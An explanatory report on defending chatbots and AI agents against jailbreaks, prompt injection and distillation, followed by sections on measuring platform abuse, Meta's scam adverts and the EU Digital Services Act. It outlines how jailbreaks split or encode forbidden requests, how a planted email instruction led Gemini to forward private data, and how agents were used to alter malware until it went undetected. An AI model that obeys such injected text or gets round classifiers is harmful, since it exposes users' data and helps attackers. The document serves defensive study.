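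Abuse of chatbots and AI agents takes three main forms. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its rules forbid. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when it processes the text for a user. In distillation, a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

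A defence against one kind of abuse may do nothing about the others. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google's AI laboratory, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions, because they look like legitimate ones, such as a request to forward an email. In distillation, each question may be harmless on its own. Companies therefore combine several defences.

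| Layer | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to refuse forbidden requests and ignore planted instructions | Wording unlike the training examples |
| Classifiers | Separate programs check the user's text and the model's answer | Requests in code or in harmless-looking pieces |
| Limited permissions | The agent has only the tools it needs | Misuse of those tools |
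| Confirmation | The user approves risky steps, such as payments | Users who approve without reading |
| Account history | The operator looks for patterns across many conversations | Work spread over many accounts |

### Checking the question and the answer

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough. Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of its chatbot Claude that had no other protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's paper, reports that 86% of them worked, although the company had deliberately included many of the most effective attacks known.

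*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that announcement, describes how the team added two classifiers. The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. It might permit explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The team translated and paraphrased these, disguised some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. Generating examples this way avoids the usual shortage of labelled attacks, and engineers can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more.

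One classifier checks the user's prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the answer is complete.

The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in the sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

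If 4.4% of prompts work, someone who tries them at random will succeed after about 23 attempts on average. But Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether a single lucky answer is correct.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break an early version of its defense with a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. In over 3,000 hours, none of the 183 people who tried succeeded. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

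In a public challenge in February 2025, by contrast, four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded in the last two days, after five days in which nobody did. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, much as a spammer uses a test mailbox to see which messages arrive. A real weapon-maker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them.

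### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Some attackers got past the first classifier by splitting a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless. Others got past the second, which couldn't see the question, by getting the model to answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used one classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

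They reduced the computation needed by adding a simple first stage, as TikTok did for its videos. This stage computes a weighted sum of the internal numbers Claude produces while writing an answer. It adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score combined the results of both.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
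|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Final two-stage system | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly saves compute, though it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

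The evidence for better security is also thin because it depends on very few flaws. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk flaw in the final system and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were no more secure than the older design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version of the system.

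Disguising a request also has a drawback for the attacker. A spammer can pad an advert without changing the offer, but a model makes more mistakes when it has to decode a hidden question and answer in code. On a difficult science test, one such disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers may find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

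### An email that gives orders

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's instructions and an outsider's text together. In the example that Shi and colleagues give, a user asks Google's model Gemini to summarise unread emails. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells Gemini to forward the user's private messages. In simplified notation, the model M produces

output = M(user's request + private data + attacker's text)

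and the attack succeeds if the output is a command that sends the private data to the attacker. Current models don't reliably separate instructions they should trust from text they should only read.

The attacker doesn't know the private data in advance, so the planted text has to work in many different conversations. Google's team wrote programs that generated such conversations, tested a planted instruction on them, and repeatedly improved it. These programs could produce a highly successful instruction against an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

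The team then trained the next model, Gemini 2.5, on successful attacks paired with the right response, which was to carry on with the user's task. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks developed against the older model fell from 92% to 18%. But when the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the strongest succeeded much more than 18% of the time.

| Where the attacker planted the instruction | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
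|---|---|---|
| Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar invitation | 100% | 94.6% |

The training had included attacks through email but not through the calendar, which may explain why it helped less there.

Shi and colleagues added a warning after the outsider's text, telling the agent not to reveal the user's private information. In the calendar test, this cut the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Similar instructions placed before the outsider's text were much less effective. The warning could also stop an agent from sharing details when the user wants it to, for instance when booking a flight. Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against attacks with several steps.

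These tests covered the models alone, and Google's products have further safeguards. The models are also old, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. The team found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The email attack works only if the agent can access private data, reads text from an outsider and can send the data out. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward anything, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. Shi and colleagues recommend combining better training with system designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as untrusted.

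But an assistant that can't send email is less useful. A compromise is to let the agent write a message and ask the user before sending it. This works only if the agent rarely asks, because someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them all, just as Axelsson feared that staff would ignore frequent alarms. The agent could instead ask only before it pays someone or writes to a new address.

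A second model can also check each step the agent takes. In one version that Google tested, the checker sees the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the outsider's text, so the attacker can't give the checker instructions directly. If the user asked for a summary, a command to send an email looks out of place. But the classifiers in Google's tests had only moderate success, and an attacker can choose an action that fits the request.

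### Testing with attackers who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail once attackers adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Google would have concluded that its new Gemini model was much safer than it was if the team had stopped at the fixed-test result of 18%.

Testers therefore need to know how the defence works and have time to design attacks against it. They should also report how much effort they spent, since surviving ten hours of attacks is much weaker evidence of safety than surviving 1,000. Old attacks, developed without the defence, are still worth running. In 8 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence that Google tried on Gemini 2.0, they did better than attacks developed against the defence. In those cases, the defence had hindered the program searching for attacks but had not made the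 model safe.

A single round of testing goes out of date as attackers learn and engineers change the model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs continuously and pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks in its live systems. It also tests whether the company's monitoring detects these jailbreaks.

### What abusers do and how companies find them

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publish reports about abusers they have banned. The companies choose notable cases, so the reports give little idea of how common each kind of abuse is.

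Abusers typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other ordinary tools, and sometimes use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Banning them from one chatbot may therefore leave most of an operation intact. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a case in which Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

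A single conversation may also look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented people, all played by Claude, exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The company also hired real people for video calls, to convince users that everyone else was real. Each chat looked like ordinary role-play, so a classifier that checked one chat at a time would have detected neither the deception nor the charges for sending messages. Someone who compared the accounts could have noticed thousands of characters following the same script.

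In another case, a Russian espionage group set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If any had, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until none detected it.

Companies find abusive accounts partly through signals from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, outside partners, and public information as sources. OpenAI (2025) linked ChatGPT accounts to a known hacking campaign, and an email address used to register one of the accounts had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

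A chatbot company can sometimes see an attacker's plans, which a social network rarely can. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who ran fake social media accounts and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. They also asked it to polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

Banned abusers can open new accounts, as on any other service. When OpenAI banned a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

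### Copying a model one question at a time

Distillation is a standard technique that companies such as Roblox use on their own models. It becomes abuse when a company uses it to copy someone else's model against the service's rules, often through fake accounts.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had caught seven Chinese companies doing this. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At the peak, over 3,500 fake accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. If each account had been limited to 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to sustain that volume, which would cost only $3,000 at 10 cents each. The limit would also obstruct programmers whose agents legitimately make hundreds of requests.

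Bans on individual accounts had little lasting effect either. When Anthropic shut down one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against all of them at once. It also requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, which makes accounts harder to replace.

Another defence makes the copied answers less useful. The companies particularly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, so Claude now gives only a summary of it. One company responded by sending over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the full reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign using the few that worked.

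Better defences can also push abuse elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model. Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which it judged less well protected.

The dispute became diplomatic on 8 September 2026, when the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint accusation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation (Associated Press, 2026).

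China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, who had not read the reports, credited China's progress to its own research, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

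The American agencies also recognise distillation as a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, so the two governments agree on more than this dispute suggests. The commerce ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the alleged use of fake accounts. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Even if Anthropic's counts of exchanges are right, they don't show how much those exchanges improved the Chinese models.

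### When one success is too many

Older anti-abuse methods work best against attacks that need many requests or accounts. Distillation takes millions of questions, and the dating-app attacks needed thousands of invented people, so setting limits, making accounts more expensive and comparing accounts can all reduce the damage. Finding a jailbreak can also take many attempts. The one high-risk flaw in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace, which should stand out if they come from one account.

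But only one person has to discover a universal jailbreak. If that person shares it with 1,000 others, 30 hours of work comes to less than two minutes per user. A spam filter that lets through one message in 1,000 can still be excellent, but a single set of correct instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster. The operator therefore has to find and fix each universal jailbreak quickly, as well as make the average attack unprofitable.

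Each successful prompt injection harms one user, but attackers can reuse the same text against many. If 10,000 people's agents read a planted instruction that steals private data 6.2% of the time, about 620 people lose data, so limits on what an agent can do matter even when the model resists most attacks.

Some dangerous requests also can't be distinguished from valuable ones. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to new painkillers or new poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of these requests through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons and can't reliably detect an expert's intent. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological help only to users it has vetted.

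Vetting has to establish who is making a request as well as who holds the account. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller who was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

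## How can anyone tell whether a defence works, and who decides how much abuse to accept?

Every service that fights abuse, including Anthropic, can count the accounts it bans but not the ones it misses, so companies tend to publish removals. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, reports that TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day. LinkedIn reported a significant jump in enforcement against inauthentic activity in the EU in the first half of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity*). X's figure of 208 suspensions a minute is also a count of removals.

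Such numbers go up when detection improves, but also when attacks increase. In this invented example, they go up while the defence gets worse.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts created | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share removed | 90% | 80% |
| Accounts removed | 900,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Accounts left | 100,000 | 400,000 |

A defence that discouraged attackers from registering would make removals fall. LinkedIn's active users in the EU grew by only about 2.5%, too little to explain the jump in enforcement. More fake accounts or better detection could explain it.

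Antipov's main complaint is that these counts don't measure effects. TikTok found one network in Kazakhstan with six accounts and nearly 493,000 followers. Each of those accounts adds as much to the total as one that TikTok deleted a minute after registration. TikTok's separate reports on influence operations list followers, but Antipov also wants to know how many people saw the posts, how long the network went unnoticed and whether its operators came back.

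### Counting what got through

Prevalence, the share of what users see or do that is abusive, is a better measure. To estimate it, the service picks views at random and has trained reviewers check them. Because it samples views rather than accounts, an account with half a million followers has far more influence on the result than one that nobody follows.

The difficulty is that abuse is rare. If a share p of views is abusive and reviewers check n of them, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about

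1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If reviewers check 10,000 views and find ten abusive ones, they would estimate that 0.1% of views are abusive, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. Narrowing that range to 0.01 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 384,000 checks, or 3,200 hours at 30 seconds each. Facebook's daily samples of 20,000 users were large enough because abuse was more common there, at 3.8% of active accounts, so the margin of error was less than 0.3 percentage points.

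Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 60% of abusive views and wrongly label 0.1% of legitimate views as abusive. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, they would report 0.16%, and most of that would be false positives. If the true prevalence halved, their estimate would fall only to 0.13%. Fake reviews that fool them aren't counted, so prevalence may seem to fall when attackers get better at imitating honest users.

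The result also depends on the company's rules. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, they wrote, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A sample judged by those rules would have missed most of what the police considered fraud. The example comes from internal documents reported by Reuters in a series collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

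Labels for payment fraud arrive late because cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge. If only half of all complaints arrive within a month, last month's fraud will look half as large as it was, and a new classifier will seem to have worked even if it did nothing. Engineers can scale up recent counts to correct for the delay, but the correction will be wrong if victims take more or less time to notice a new kind of fraud than the old kind.

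Outsiders can rarely draw a random sample, so they check what they can search. In 2024, Japanese regulators tested Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its adverts. According to Reuters, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts they found. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and for four days they found none. Staff said they were managing "prevalence perception". Meta replied that this was not misleading, because the deleted adverts had gone from its platforms as well as from the library. Even if so, regulators could no longer learn much from these searches about scams that used other words.

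### Leaving some users unprotected

Even when a service measures prevalence accurately, it can't tell from the figure alone what caused a change. Spam may fall because a filter improved or because the police arrested a gang. To measure the effect of a defence, the service can keep a holdout group, a random sample of users who don't receive it. Suppose that in one month scammers take money from 5 in every 1,000 people in the holdout group and 3 in every 1,000 of everyone else. The defence then prevents about 40% of the scams.

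But the service has knowingly left people exposed. If the holdout group is 1% of 100 million users, 2,000 more people lose money that month than if the service had protected everyone. Much of this harm is unnecessary, because with a holdout group of 10,000 the service would detect a difference of that size about 80% of the time, and only about 20 more people would lose money.

The argument for holdout groups is that nobody knows beforehand whether a defence works or how many honest people it will block. Without a test, a useless defence could annoy everyone for years. This argument weakens once the answer is clear. People in a holdout group also usually haven't agreed to take part, unlike patients in a medical trial. A permanent group is therefore the hardest to justify, although it is also the best way to notice that attackers have adapted. A service can reduce the problem by using holdout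 groups for nuisances such as fake likes but not for stolen accounts, or by comparing two defences with each other, as Meta did in its trials against scrapers.

Holdout groups can also mislead. If attackers can't tell who is unprotected, a defence that makes scams unprofitable may drive the attackers away from everybody, and the holdout group will look as safe as the rest. If they can tell, they will concentrate on the holdout group, and the defence will look better than it is.

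Something like the second problem occurred when Taiwan and Singapore made platforms verify advertisers' identities. Meta's tests showed that this immediately cut scam adverts there by as much as 29%, according to Reuters. But when Meta couldn't show an unverified advertiser's adverts in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in other countries. A researcher who compared Taiwan with those countries would have counted the displaced adverts twice, once as a fall in Taiwan and again as a rise elsewhere.

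### Appeals and the price of an attack

Appeals reveal the opposite mistake, which is acting against innocent people. Suppose a service disables a million accounts, 50,000 owners appeal and the service restores 10,000. It then knows of 10,000 mistakes, or 1% of the accounts it disabled. If the owners who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the true number would be 200,000. It is probably lower than that, because spammers have less reason to appeal, but higher than 10,000, because some innocent people don't know how to appeal or give up. The service would learn more by rechecking a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody challenged.

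Outsiders don't need the company's help to measure what an attack costs. In November 2025, a Reuters reporter paid three advertising agencies $30 or less each, plus commission, for accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Some agencies advertised accounts that Meta's automatic systems treat leniently. The reporter's adverts, which promised investors an implausible return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 users.

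Three purchases show that access was cheap, but they don't show what a scammer typically pays. Prices also depend on things other than the defence, such as the cost of SIM cards, and don't reflect how long an account will last.

### How sure should a service be before it acts?

No measurement can settle how much abuse a service should accept, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, C the cost of wrongly acting against a legitimate one, and H the harm of leaving an abusive one alone. The expected losses are

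- acting: (1 − p) × C
- not acting: p × H

Acting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + H)

| Cost of a wrongful action | Act when the probability of abuse exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-ninth of the harm of a missed one | 10% |
| Equal to it | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 80% |
| 19 times as high | 95% |

C is small for a CAPTCHA, so a service can use one on weak evidence, but a permanent ban needs much stronger evidence. H should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If a banned scammer can return the next day with a new account, the ban prevents little harm, so the threshold rises.

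The rule works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 95 of every 100 accounts with a score of 95% are abusive. When attackers change their methods, the scores can become inaccurate without anyone noticing.

### Scam adverts at Meta

On 6 November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If a ban had been its only possible response, the rule above would imply that Meta treated a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. But Meta also made suspects below the threshold pay more to win its advertising auctions. Meta said that in tests of these "penalty bids", scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly. However, a fraudster who earns enough from each victim can afford the higher price, which goes to Meta.

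According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which earned the company about $7 billion a year.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give the corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. The number of removals doesn't show how many scam adverts Meta missed. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people give up reporting them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected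 96% of valid reports about scammers who messaged users.

Whether a 95% threshold is reasonable depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a wrongful ban does $1,900 of damage, while a missed fraudster takes $10,000 from victims and costs the company $100 in complaints and fines. A company that counted only its own $100 would ban an account when the probability of fraud reached 95%. If it also counted the victims' money, it would ban at about 16%.

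A company may even count the income it loses by banning a real fraudster. If that income is R, the threshold becomes

C ÷ (C + H − R)

In the example, an R of $50 raises the company's threshold from 95% to over 97%. If R is $100 or more, no amount of certainty justifies a ban. Something similar seems to have affected Meta's budget. In the first half of 2025, according to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The limit counted lost income from scams as well as from honest adverts blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

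Reuters followed this in December with a report on Chinese advertisers. According to the report, Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. The share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024 while a special team worked on the problem, then rose to about 16% by mid-2025 after Meta disbanded the team. There was no control group, but this is fairly good evidence that the team made a difference. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

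### Who pays for a mistake?

Payment companies and shops have the opposite incentive, because one of them often has to cover a fraudulent card payment. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that global losses from payment fraud rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020. Suppose a shop earns $5 on an honest sale and loses $100 on a fraudulent one. It will refuse a payment if the chance of fraud is above 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%, so it will refuse many payments that are almost certainly honest. If each honest customer it refused never came back, costing it another $95 in future profit, the threshold would be 50%.

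An operator that bears the losses from fraud may be too strict, because honest customers bear some of the harm from its mistakes. Lunghi and colleagues warn that cumbersome checks could put the whole online payment business at risk. An operator that earns money from abuse is likely to be too lenient.

The law can change these incentives, as Taiwan's did. According to Reuters, regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam advert from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

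Elsewhere, Meta had a financial reason to delay verifying advertisers. Its staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been nearly $8 billion in 2024. They expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam adverts, while the company was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced to and called verification "not a silver bullet". He said that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

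Making platforms repay victims would change their financial incentives more. According to one internal analysis, such rules in Europe and Britain could cost Meta an estimated $9.3 billion at most. American courts have so far given victims less help. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' adverts on Facebook (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another judge dismissed two suits over adverts linked to nearly $30 million of investors' losses, because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

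Other cases continue. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others post, doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta has told a court that its terms of service don't commit it to the "impossible task" of keeping every user from seeing any misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

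### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't set a threshold or a permitted level of abuse. It requires platforms to explain and justify their choices, mainly through these duties:

- **Reports:** users must have an easy way to report illegal content.
- **Reasons:** a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must tell the user why. It needn't do so for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so it doesn't have to help spammers improve.
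- **Appeals:** users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body.
- **Transparency reports:** platforms must publish figures on their moderation, including indicators of how often their automated systems make mistakes.
- **Risk assessments:** platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their service could spread illegal content or cause other serious harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

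The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. By early December 2026 it had fined only two (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). The Commission also found X's public database of adverts unreliable and hard to use. X appealed, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accusing officials of "prosecutorial bias" (Brussels Signal, *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court*, 2026).

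The European Commission issued the second fine, of €200 million, to the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of testing its own service. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. The testers selected the products, so their results don't show how common unsafe goods are across the site, but Temu had no comparable evidence of its own. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, not its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

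Meta avoided a fine over its reporting and appeals tools by making commitments, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026. Users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). People who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. Easier reporting will probably produce more reports, so a rise next year won't necessarily mean more abuse.

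Three days later, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission also found that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks.

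Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams and 159 million adverts in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission's figures, millions of adverts with billions of views, are more useful, but they don't give the prevalence either without the total number of views.

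Meta can still respond before the Commission decides. Meta's revenue in 2025 was over $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. That is well above the $1 billion its staff expected and the $7 billion a year they attributed to high-risk scam adverts. However, both fines so far have been far smaller than the maximum.

Stricter enforcement would also catch more honest people. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that Meta's commitments don't solve the problem of unjustified account bans. If Meta lowered its threshold for banning advertisers from 95% to 80%, and its scores were accurate, between 5% and 20% of the extra bans would hit honest businesses.
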